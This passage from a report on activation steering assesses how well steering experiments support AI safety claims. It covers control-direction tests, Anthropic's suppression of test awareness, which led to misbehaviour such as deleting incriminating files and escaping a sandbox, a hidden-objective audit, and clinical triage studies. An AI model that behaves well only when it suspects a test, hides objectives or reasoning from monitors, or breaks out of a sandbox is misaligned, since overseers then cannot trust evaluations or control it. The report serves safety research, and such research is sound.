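where ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Once κ is the same for every direction, the effects differ only in how much of the disturbance goes towards the behaviour, which is what a test of specificity should measure.

The choice of neutral prompts can still bias the comparison. If the triage developer used cooking recipes, the hazard direction might hardly affect them. The search would then allow a very high strength, and the direction would look more effective than controls that disturb recipes more easily. A reviewer therefore needs to see the prompts as well as the budget.

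### Three families of control directions

*SteerCheck* compares the tested direction with three families of controls, all matched to the same budget:

- Isotropic controls are ordinary random directions, with no preference for any part of the space.
- PCA controls are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most, which principal component analysis (PCA) identifies.
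- Sign-randomized controls reuse the contrast pairs. For each pair, a coin flip decides whether to swap the two members before averaging.

The third family is the most demanding because it keeps the same texts, model and method of calculation, and scrambles only the labels. In the toy model from the introduction to steering, the pair differences were (4, 3) and (2, 5), averaging (3, 4). Swapping the labels in the second pair turns its difference into (−2, −5) and changes the average to (1, −1).

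If the labels carried no information, the real direction would be one more random outcome of the coin flips used in the sign-randomized controls. This requires exchangeability, meaning that without the labelled concept, either member of a pair could equally well have come first. The main test concerned anti-sycophancy, the tendency to contradict users who are wrong. In every contrast pair, the positive answer began with "No" and the negative answer with "Yes", so a direction built from these pairs might represent saying no rather than anti-sycophancy and still beat the controls.

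### The rule for passing

The researchers built the anti-sycophancy direction with CAA and added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. For each of 128 test items, they measured how far steering moved the model's preference between two answers. They then compared the average effect and the seventh-smallest effect, which is roughly the boundary of the worst 5%, with the same statistics for the controls.

To pass, the direction had to beat all three families on both statistics. The second requirement addresses the concern behind Assumption 1, that an average can hide reversals, by checking the items on which steering works worst.

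"Beat" has an exact meaning here. If k of the B controls in a family do at least as well as the tested direction, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The researchers used 320 controls per family, so when no control matches the direction's effect, the p-value is 1/321, or about .0031. They adjusted the three families' p-values with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. This raises 1/321 to 3/321, or about .00935, just under the required level of .01. An earlier run with 100 controls per family could not have met that level, because its lowest possible adjusted value was 3/101, or about .03.

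The tested direction had an average effect of 4.23. The controls did as follows:

| Control family | Effect exceeded by the top 5% of controls | Controls that matched or beat the direction | Adjusted p | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | .00935 | Pass |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | .00935 | Pass |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | .0156 | Fail |

For the sign-randomized family, p = 5/321 = .0156. Holm's method leaves this value unchanged because it is the largest of the three p-values. The test failed narrowly, since two exceedances instead of four would have given 3/321 and a pass. A developer who had tested only against random directions would have reported a specific effect.

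The direction also failed the tail test against all three families, with adjusted p-values of .79 to .97. The seventh-smallest effect was −1.5, so steering moved at least seven items the wrong way by 1.5 or more. However, failing the test is only weak evidence that the direction isn't specific. The researchers had not checked how often the test would detect a specific direction, so the failure may reflect low power.

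They checked the power of the average-effect test by building artificial directions with a known cosine similarity to ∇s and running them through a looser version of the comparison. Directions with a similarity of 0.20 passed against all three families, but those at 0.15 or below did not. The real direction had a similarity of 0.154, so the test was likely to give a negative result for any direction about as well aligned with the behaviour as this one.

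### Why the shuffled controls resemble the original

Scrambling the labels does not always remove the original direction. In the toy model, the two coin flips have four equally likely outcomes: (3, 4), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, −4). One of these is the original direction and another is its opposite.

Using more pairs does not solve the problem. With 128 pairs, the coin flips make the average much shorter, but they shrink the part along the original direction and the rest in the same proportion, and matching the budget then scales the control back up. In the Qwen experiment, the cosine similarity between the sign-randomized controls and the real direction had a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.014 for isotropic controls. About 25% of the sign-randomized controls had a cosine of at least 0.5, compared with 8% of the PCA controls and none of the isotropic ones. The four controls that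 beat the real direction were close copies of it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

The researchers call this "alignment leakage" and predict it with a figure they name A:

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Here dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the average difference scaled to length one, and rms is the root mean square. A is near 1 if every pair differs along the same line and near 0 if their differences have little in common. A approximates the standard deviation of the controls' cosines. For the Qwen direction, A was 0.61, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and set of pairs, A had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated spread. A developer can calculate A from the stored activations without running the model again.

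Braun and colleagues found that steering is more reliable when the contrast pairs agree with one another, and A rises with that agreement. Sign-randomized controls therefore most closely resemble the directions that are most likely to work reliably.

The same pattern may explain some of Raj's results. On average, Raj's matched controls had almost no effect. But Raj also compared each of 109 steering settings with 20 controls from each of three families. Steering exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the controls in 96% of settings for random directions of equal length, 84% for random directions with equal disturbance, and 72% for shuffled labels. In Llama 3.1, the figure for shuffled labels was 53%. Some shuffled controls point towards the original direction and others point away from it, so their effects cancel out in the average but widen the range. With 20 controls per family in each setting,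 a percentile is a rough guide, and Raj treats these shares as descriptive.

Leakage does not invalidate the p-value of .0156, which depends on exchangeability and not on the angle between directions. It limits what the comparison can distinguish, because close copies of a direction will always have similar effects. The *SteerCheck* researchers therefore also plotted the effects of all 960 controls against their similarity to the real direction:

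| Cosine similarity to the real direction | Average effect, as a share of the real direction's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The first row shows that direction matters. Pointing the opposite way reversed the effect, as did the exact negative of the real direction (−3.90). But a direction with a cosine of 0.30, more than 70 degrees away, still produced nearly three-quarters of the effect, enough to beat the random controls. If the triage assistant behaved the same way, a panic direction only loosely related to hazard would pass a random-direction test under the label "hazard". This fits the argument that steering directions are not identifiable, although the curve comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model. The researchers also observed the angles rather than assigning them, so other differences between the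 families could contribute to the result.

### Showing that a direction can pass

A failed test means little if nothing can pass it. The researchers therefore ran a second study with a behaviour that should be easy to attribute, continuing an English text in French. For comparison, they included a direction for making text less toxic. They used Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 512 test items and 999 controls per family:

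| Model | Direction | Average effect | Effect near the worst 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | French | 12.5 | 7.17 | Pass |
| Qwen3-14B | Less toxic | 1.12 | −0.285 | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | French | 1.23 | 0.534 | Pass |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Less toxic | 2.65 | 0.611 | Pass |

Both French directions passed the whole test, including the tail, so the rule is strict but can be met. However, the sign-randomized controls in this study were designed differently. In every block of 16 pairs, exactly eight kept their order and eight were swapped, which should cancel much of what the pairs share. The results therefore do not show that the French directions would have beaten the freely shuffled controls used to test the anti-sycophancy direction.

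The three passes are also fragile. The researchers used a parameter, Γ, to examine what would happen if the pairs were not perfectly exchangeable. In analyses of this kind, Γ usually limits how unequal the odds of the two orders may be. At Γ = 1 the two orders are equally likely, and at Γ = 1.10 one order can have a probability of up to 52.4%. None of the three results still passed under a cautious calculation at Γ = 1.10. Real contrast pairs could easily contain a bias that small, for example if emergency messages were slightly longer than routine ones.

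### New facts and mirrored questions

The researchers also tested whether the anti-sycophancy result would hold on new material. They built new directions and test items from a fact-checking dataset and ran them on the two models above and Gemma 3 (27 billion weights). Steering shifted the preference between answers as expected only in Qwen. In Gemma, it moved the average slightly the wrong way. Answer accuracy did not improve reliably in any of the three models, and none passed the full specificity test.

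A more revealing experiment used mirrored prompts for 64 science facts, one from a user who had the fact wrong and one from a user who had it right. A model that follows the truth should correct the first user and agree with the second. The researchers steered two models with the earlier directions and scored each model in two ways. In all four cases, steering raised the score for correcting the mistaken user, and in three it also lowered the score for agreeing with the user who was right.

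This looks like a tendency to contradict people, as one would expect from contrast pairs whose positive answers all begin with "No". In the fourth case, the score for agreeing with the correct user did not fall. But the number of mistaken users who received the right answer went from 51 to 50 out of 64, so the score rose even though the answers did not improve.

The triage developer could use the same idea to test whether the direction represents hazard or panic, by removing it on calm emergencies, panicked emergencies, calm routine messages and panicked routine messages. If removal lowers escalation only for the panicked messages, the direction probably represents panic, which no number of random controls could show.

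### Beating the controls with the wrong concept

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes directions that do far better than random controls but often follow something other than their labels. The researchers built directions for judging whether behaviour in a given setting is taboo, normal or expected. In the pairs used to build them, option A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. The researchers then kept each direction fixed and reassigned the letters in the test questions. A direction that represented "expected" should favour whichever letter now carried that meaning.

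The steering directions partly encoded a tendency to choose a particular answer letter, such as "C". With the original letters, steering moved the scores by 4.63 in the intended direction, after subtracting the effect of random controls. When the letters were reassigned in five other ways, steering still moved the scores by 3.00 to 4.13 towards the original letter, while the effect in favour of the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

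The part of each direction that affects the choice of letter accounted for 15% of the direction's squared length but 96% of the letter effect. When the researchers read the activations before the answer options appeared, the letter effect almost vanished. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports a related result in which the unsteered models followed a reassignment of the output labels, but the steering effect did not reverse.

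This does not always happen. Gao and colleagues found that steering followed the meaning on a dataset of social judgements, and Qwen differed from the other three models on a test of logical relations. A developer therefore has to check each case. For the triage assistant, if "A" meant escalate and "B" meant queue in the contrast pairs, the developer can swap the letters and apply the same direction again.

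### Calibrating an automatic judge

Preferences between fixed answers are easy to score, but free text needs a judge. Many steering studies use a language model as the judge, and its mistakes can create a false effect or hide a real one. In *SteerCheck*, three people rated 1,368 replies from the mirrored experiment without knowing which came from a steered model, and they agreed almost perfectly. By their ratings, steering made DeepSeek 17 percentage points more likely to state the correct fact to mistaken users, without harming its replies to users who were right. Qwen showed no reliable improvement. The fixed-answer test had given the opposite result, favouring Qwen.

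The researchers then compared an automatic judge, Gemma 3, with the human ratings. They had decided in advance that it needed a macro-F1 of at least 0.80. It scored 0.562 overall and zero on one of the main categories, where it identified no cases correctly. The judge had labelled nearly 250,000 replies, about 180 for every reply rated by humans, and the researchers downgraded all these labels to exploratory evidence.

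Automatic judges can perform better than this. On other steering tasks, Gao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the median score from three language models and human scores for 180 replies. The difference could be due to the judges, the tasks or the scoring rules, so a good result in one study may not hold in another. A safety case that relies on an automatic judge should compare its scores with human ratings on the same kind of reply. For triage, the human raters should be clinicians, because a lay reader may also miss a poor answer.

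### Deciding the rules in advance

An audit with three families, two statistics, several layers and many possible strengths gives a developer many chances to find a favourable result. Preregistration limits this by requiring researchers to write down the hypotheses, thresholds and number of controls before they see the outcome, and to report the result whatever it is. *SteerCheck* also recorded a digital fingerprint of each direction before any test output was examined, so that nobody could swap the direction unnoticed later. It kept failed and abandoned runs in the record, including an earlier study in which the effects had the opposite sign to that expected.

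The preregistered rules prevented the researchers from dropping the tail test after the direction failed it. But preregistering a poorly understood test does not make it informative. The researchers chose sign-randomized controls as their strongest comparison before anyone had measured how closely these controls resemble the original direction. They report that this measurement came from a later analysis, and they did not change the verdict because of it.

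They summarise the method in six steps:

1. Fix the neutral prompts, the number of tokens and the budget, so that every direction causes the same disturbance.
2. Set the strength of every direction, real or control, on the neutral prompts alone.
3. Record each control's similarity to the real direction and plot it against the effect. This reveals whether quite different directions would have done almost as well.
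4. For sign-randomized controls, publish A and the distribution of cosine similarities.
5. Report separate results for the change in score, the comparison with controls, the reversed direction and the accuracy of answers, for each model and layer.
6. Before drawing a negative conclusion, plant directions of known alignment and find out how strong an alignment the test can detect.

A positive claim requires steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, and a negative one requires steps 4 and 6. The 320 controls per family, plus the real direction and its reverse, make 962 directions to run. Running them all on the 400 triage messages would take 384,800 decisions by the assistant, plus the search for each strength.

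### What the audit adds to a safety case

In Goal Structuring Notation, a successful audit would replace Assumption 4 with a goal that has its own evidence:

- Goal G6: At equal disturbance on neutral prompts, adding the hazard direction raises escalation more than the control directions do.
- Context C3: The neutral prompts, budget, layer and model version, with the similarity of each control to the hazard direction.
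- Assumption A1: Apart from hazard, nothing systematically separates the two messages in a contrast pair.
- Solution SN4: Results for the hazard direction, its reverse and 960 controls.

G6 rules out the possibility that any equally strong disturbance would have had the same effect. It does not establish what the direction represents, so it supports goal G2, the claim about hazard, only if assumption A1 holds. A1 could be false if the direction represents panic, message length or answer letters instead. Reviewers can test A1 by reading the pairs and running mirrored or relabelled questions.

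If the direction does not pass, the developer cannot assert G6, but steering may still have an effect. The anti-sycophancy direction moved the average by 4.23, nearly four times the 1.12 for isotropic controls, and reversing it reversed the effect. A failure may mean that the effect is not specific, that there were too few test items or that the controls were near copies. Only the sixth step can show whether the test had a fair chance of detecting a specific effect. A developer also cannot use a failed audit to argue that a suspicious direction, such as one for deception, is harmless.

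The evidence for the method is narrow. The main experiments test one behaviour, using CAA directions at one layer in each model. The measurements of alignment leakage cover more layers, but only two related series of Qwen models. The human ratings cover 64 facts and replies of at most 64 tokens, and nearly all the replies reached that limit. A developer could apply the six steps to a triage assistant, but would have to establish the assistant's own sensitivity, leakage and detection limits.

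## Interventions in AI developers' own safety reports

Most of the steering experiments described so far used open models that the researchers had no plans to sell. Developers have also begun to steer their own models before release, and they publish the results in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what the company believed was the first such audit of a leading model's internals.

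The audit addressed the risk that models behave better when they recognise a test, which would make behavioural tests a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic had found that models rarely did anything harmful once they had written that a scenario looked like a test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this more often as training went on. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that this "evaluation awareness" partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Discarding every transcript that mentions a test would not solve the problem if the model sometimes recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic therefore tried to suppress the model's recognition of tests and measured misbehaviour again.

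### Fourteen directions

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On tests of misbehaviour, several features for fake or fictional content were much more active in the final version. The researchers selected four features from this comparison, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". They found six more by less systematic means, for example by looking at which features were active when the model mentioned a test.

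Four other directions each came from a single contrast pair. One was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario".

To suppress a direction, the researchers added it with a negative strength at every token. Unlike ablation, this can overshoot. An SAE feature is never negative, but subtracting 5 units from a feature with a value of 2 leaves the activation at −3 along that direction. This may put the model in a state that no real conversation would cause.

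Anthropic chose the intervention strengths by trial and error, looking for large effects without much loss of coherence, and used a classifier to remove garbled transcripts before scoring. This is a reasonable way to search for bad behaviour, but a less reasonable way to estimate how often it occurs, because the researchers chose settings that produced large effects.

### Misbehaviour under suppression

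The main test set had 100 invented scenarios in which the model works on its own and has an opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting evidence against itself during a maintenance window. Two other sets concerned sabotage of research and financial crime:

| Test set | Unsteered model mentioned a test | Unsteered model misbehaved | Misbehaviour under suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% at most |
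| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent at most |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Summaries often give this result as a rise from 0% to 8%, which is correct for the most effective of the 14 directions on the first test set. Most of the other directions produced misbehaviour rates of 1% to 5%, or no misbehaviour. If the 100 scenarios are a random sample of such situations, 8 cases of misbehaviour are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

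The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the invented scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios without any steering. Anthropic relied on the comparison with Sonnet 4 when it judged the new model to be an improvement. The comparison is, if anything, unfair to the new model, because nobody suppressed Sonnet 4's recognition of tests. But it supports only a relative claim, so a safety case would still need a separate argument that Sonnet 4's behaviour had been acceptable.

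An early version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to suppression than the final version, and with some directions suppressed, it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that later training had made some real improvement to the model's behavior as well as increasing its awareness of tests.

The researchers also suppressed the directions during longer conversations, in which another model acted as an auditor and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" notably increased such behaviour. In one scenario, the model managed a mine whose runoff was poisoning villages downstream. The unsteered model identified the situation as a likely test and declined to take part, but with the feature suppressed it kept maximising production. The added bad behaviour was mostly compliance with harmful instructions, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was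 pursuing aims of its own.

As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the other SAE features. None produced any misbehaviour in the invented scenarios. This is a better control than random vectors, because SAE features are directions that the model's activations use. But with only ten controls, a direction that beats them all has a p-value of 1/11, or about .09, by the formula that *SteerCheck* uses. The evidence is stronger for the directions as a group, since several of them produced misbehaviour. The controls were not matched in length to the four contrast-pair directions. Random features may also have little to do with the scenarios, so a more demanding comparison would use features that are just as active on the same prompts but unrelated to testing, such as features for office email.

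### From the suppressed model to the deployed one

Anthropic ran the suppression experiment to learn how the model would behave if it believed a situation was real. The experiment can show this only if the steered model behaves as the unsteered model would under that belief. Assumption 5, that a result carries over to the deployed model on real cases, includes this condition and also requires the test scenarios to resemble real ones.

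A simple calculation shows how the first half can fail. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves in a share m of the scenarios that it takes for real. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the measured rate is

(1 − r) × m

With r = 90% and m = 10%, the tests show misbehaviour in 1% of scenarios. Perfect suppression would reduce r to zero and give a measured rate of 10%. Suppression that only halves r, to 45%, would give 5.5%, which is too low. If the steering also damages the model's judgement, so that m rises to 30%, the measured rate becomes 16.5%, which is too high. Since both errors can occur together, the rate measured under suppression is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate in deployment.

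Anthropic's results don't rule out that the steered model still recognised tests, or that steering impaired its reasoning. All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files without ever calling the situation a test, and the steered model deleted them. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the unsteered model refused partly because it recognised the test. However, the steered model deleted the files without any written reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves without steering. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning.

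The directions might also combine recognition of tests with something closer to ethics. Anthropic considers this less likely, because its contrast pairs do not mention good or bad behaviour and its features do not seem to encode it. This argument is not fully convincing for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which makes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" more probable. Suppressing that feature could make the model worse at noticing fraud, and so more likely to misbehave even if it still recognised the test. The random controls do not rule this out, because none was chosen to affect the detection of wrongdoing.

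If the features normally restrain the model, they should be more active in unsteered runs where it behaves well. Anthropic checked this with 1,000 runs of the early version. Among runs that did not mention a test, feature activity predicted good behaviour better than chance, but only weakly. The features seem to play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour, but they leave most of the variation between runs unexplained.

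The financial crime scenarios offer a simpler check that needs no steering. The model mentioned a test in only 10% of them and never misbehaved. This is mild evidence that it behaves well when it doesn't recognise a test, though it may recognise one without saying so.

A more direct check would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trains models to act differently when they are being evaluated. Suppose researchers train a triage assistant to escalate 95% of emergencies in tests and 80% in ordinary use. They could then use steering to suppress its recognition of tests and see whether escalation in tests falls to about 80%. That result would show that the method can work, though a trained-in difference may be easier to suppress than one that arises by itself. A fall to 60% would mean that the steering also does other damage.

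Even perfect suppression would not support the other half of the assumption. An 8% rate applies to scenarios written to tempt the model. If one real task in 100,000 offered a similar temptation, the same rate would mean 0.8 cases per million tasks, but nobody knows how common such temptations are. Anthropic concludes that it needs more realistic tests.

The experiment therefore gives a good reason to doubt the reassuring 0% result, but it is less useful for producing a figure to replace it. A developer who wanted to cite an unchanged result as reassurance would also need the separate checks from Anthropic's 2024 sketch to show that the steering had worked.

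### System cards in 2026

Anthropic repeated the exercise for later models. Its main finding for Claude Opus 4.6, reported in the model's *System Card* (2026) and quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was that suppression led to "modest increases" in some forms of misbehaviour. Anthropic also reported signs that the model can often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. thezvi agreed that this was not yet distorting the results much, and predicted that later Opus models would recognise tests more reliably and mention them less.

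Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic searched the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, released to a restricted group in April, for unspoken recognition that it was being tested, and then suppressed that recognition. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 the same month, even though suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in that model than in recent earlier ones. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to check the alignment section of the Opus 4.7 card for omissions, the model listed this finding among the issues that had received the most attention inside the company.

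In June, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. A report of "modest" effects is hard to use in a safety case unless the developer has set a limit beforehand, as in goal G5 of the triage example.

These experiments do not seem to have decided any release. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes this to incidents during cybersecurity tests in which models misbehaved. The same card places its analyses of model internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment. This is sensible, since the analyses test other evidence and do not establish safety themselves.

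Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, along with Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, which Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. It also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The fall in sandbox violations could reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both. Running the same scenarios with test recognition suppressed could help distinguish these explanations, within the limits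 already described.

Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. An investigator model with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of simulated audits, and a judge scored how far Mythos 5.2's internal belief that it was being tested had shaped its actions. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the judge connected this belief to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card contains little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes behaviour.

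The objection is fair, since the judge's scores are observations, not interventions. As a rough illustration, suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all transcripts, but never in the 43% where recognizing the test shapes a choice. Its rate in the other 57% is then 1%/0.57, or about 1.8%. If recognition were the only difference between the two groups, 1.8% would also be the overall rate without recognition. But the scenarios that look most like tests may also give the model the strongest incentives to misbehave, in which case the rate without recognition could be much higher.

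*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, makes similar criticisms. It argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and that its automated evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they assess, so their agreement may only reflect a shared blind spot. The post claims that some verdicts are more confident than the methods allow, but it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

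### Judging a method by proxy tasks

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment has influenced researchers' views on how to judge interpretability. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now works on problems that matter directly for safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests researchers can run today in place of a goal they cannot yet test. If the goal is to know how future models behave when nobody is watching, a proxy task could be to make a current model treat an obvious test as real. The team advises researchers to try simple methods first, such as prompting, probes or steering, and to design new ones only if these fail.

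Under this approach, someone who claims to have found the "deception direction" has to show that it improves on a simple method at some task, such as catching lies that a reader of the transcript would miss. A plausible label and a few striking examples would not be enough. The approach also gives a safety case evidence that reviewers can check.

Nanda (2025), the team's leader, used the Sonnet 4.5 case in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as an example of simple steering working better than complex methods. But according to the system card, ten of the 14 directions came from an SAE, one of the more complex methods. In the long conversations, one SAE feature and one contrast-pair direction each increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The case shows that steering was useful before anyone fully understood the mechanism, but not that the SAE was unnecessary.

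The main difficulty with proxy tasks is that a proxy can stop tracking safety without anyone noticing. For example, a developer might judge how well it has suppressed a model's recognition of tests by how much less often the model mentions them, which works while the model mentions most of the tests it recognises. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic accidentally trained Mythos and Opus 4.7 in a way that put pressure on their written reasoning, which may have taught them to leave out what looks bad to a monitor. In a model like that, mentions of tests could fall to almost nothing while recognition stayed the same, so the developer's score would improve even as it became worse evidence of safety.

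The Google DeepMind team knows that a measure can fail once people optimise for it, and it recommends that researchers attack their own proxies. It doesn't specify who should do this, how often, or what result should make them abandon a proxy. Discovering a failure late wastes some work in ordinary research, but in a safety case the model may already be in use by then. A developer who cites a proxy should therefore state in advance what would show that it had failed. In the example, this could be a mismatch between what the model writes and what a separate reading of its activations indicates.

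*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the broader criticism that pursuing scores crowds out the pursuit of understanding. Its example is tools that turn activations into written explanations. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the explanation may describe thoughts the model never had. This criticism matters for safety claims that depend on understanding, such as the triage assistant's goal G2, and much less for claims about measured behaviour.

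Another commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that the most important discoveries could hardly have been planned around their eventual uses, and gives the example of Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world. This may be a good reason to fund research without an immediate purpose. It is a weaker objection to using proxy tasks as a standard for safety cases, because a regulator has to decide on the evidence that exists now.

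### An audit with a planted answer

A proxy is easier to trust when it can be tested against a known answer. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, set up such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. For instance, after training on documents claiming that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, the model added chocolate where it did not belong. It also learned not to reveal its objective of exploiting these flaws when asked.

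Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used SAE features, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

The exercise is encouraging evidence for audits with deep access, but it does not isolate the contribution of access to activations. The successful teams also had the training data, which included documents about flawed reward models, a strong clue for anyone who searches for them. A cleaner design would give some teams only the weights and others only the data. Teams also used SAEs mainly to read features and form a suspicion, so the SAE work is weaker evidence for steering than for interpretability in general.

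One model and four teams are too few to establish how often an audit would miss an objective, or how often it would raise a false alarm about a model that had none. An objective that arose by accident might also leave no documents to find. The fourth team's result still matters for latent absence claims (claims that a model lacks a hidden property, such as a concealed objective). That team failed to find the model's concealed objective using the same kind of access that a hospital or bank has when it rents a model.

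## Experiments on clinical and financial tasks

Assumption 5 in the triage argument is that a result carries over to the deployed model on real cases. Anthropic's experiments mainly concerned whether a steered model can stand in for an unsteered one. The assumption also depends on the cases, and most steering research uses quiz questions or requests to mention coffee, which are very different from a patient's message or a loan application. A few studies have intervened on models doing clinical work, and one of them closely resembles the triage example.

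### A triage test with 400 cases

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to make language models catch hazards they had missed. A physician wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of these described a hazard. The other 200 were messages from real patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and only 12 described a hazard. Three physicians judged each case independently and settled disagreements by consensus. "Hazard" was a broad category that included anaphylaxis and children's overdoses, but also 16 cases about prescription adherence and 21 about privacy.

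The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a general-purpose model with 7 billion weights, and Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model. A concept bottleneck model passes information through a layer of named concepts (33,732 medical ones in this case) that a user can read and overwrite. Each model wrote free-text advice, and a program searched it for phrases such as "call 911" or "contact your provider". If the program found one, the case counted as a detected hazard.

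Steerling detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35% sensitivity), and Qwen detected 65 (45%). Qwen also raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases.

### What Qwen's activations contained

The researchers trained a linear probe at each of Qwen's 28 layers to tell hazards from benign cases. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning it had a 98.2% chance of scoring a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen benign case. Guessing would give 50%. Basu and colleagues subtract the 45% sensitivity from the AUROC and call the remaining 53 points a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

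The subtraction mixes two measures. AUROC measures how well scores rank hazards above benign cases, while sensitivity is the share of hazards correctly identified. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 96% of cases correctly and Qwen's replies classified 70% correctly (65 hazards and 216 benign cases, out of 400 cases in total), a gap of 26 points.

The scoring also understated Qwen's sensitivity. The phrase search missed advice addressed to the care coordinator, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined search, Qwen's measured sensitivity rose to 73%, or 105 of 144 hazards. The refined search may still miss some sensible replies, because a good answer to a privacy concern need not mention a doctor or an ambulance.

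The probe may have relied partly on where each case came from. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. A classifier that used only the source of each case would label 320 of the 400 correctly and have an AUROC of 83%. The paper reports the probe's results only for both sources combined, so it is unclear how much the probe relied on this difference. A probe at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, reached 96%, so vocabulary or style may separate most of the cases.

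Qwen missed 39 hazards even under the refined scoring, so some gap probably remains. A probe that detects hazards in the triage assistant's activations would therefore not establish goal G2.

### Four ways of intervening

The researchers used all four methods to try to turn missed hazards into detected ones. In Steerling, they set the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard to values from 0 to 1. In Qwen, they trained an SAE, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and clamped the top 20 at their average values in detected hazards.

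The other two methods added a direction to Qwen's activations. In both, the direction was the average activation for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones, scaled to length one. One method used layer 22 and the other used layer 23, where the best probe was. The paper calls the layer 22 method activation patching, but this report counts it as steering because it copies nothing from one run to another.

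"Corrected" in the table means that a model detected a hazard it had missed before, and "lost" means that it missed a hazard it had detected before. The Steerling figures cover only the cases the physician wrote.

| Intervention | Corrected | Lost | Corrected by random control | Lost by random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
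| Qwen, SAE features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Qwen, layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Qwen, layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run | Not run |

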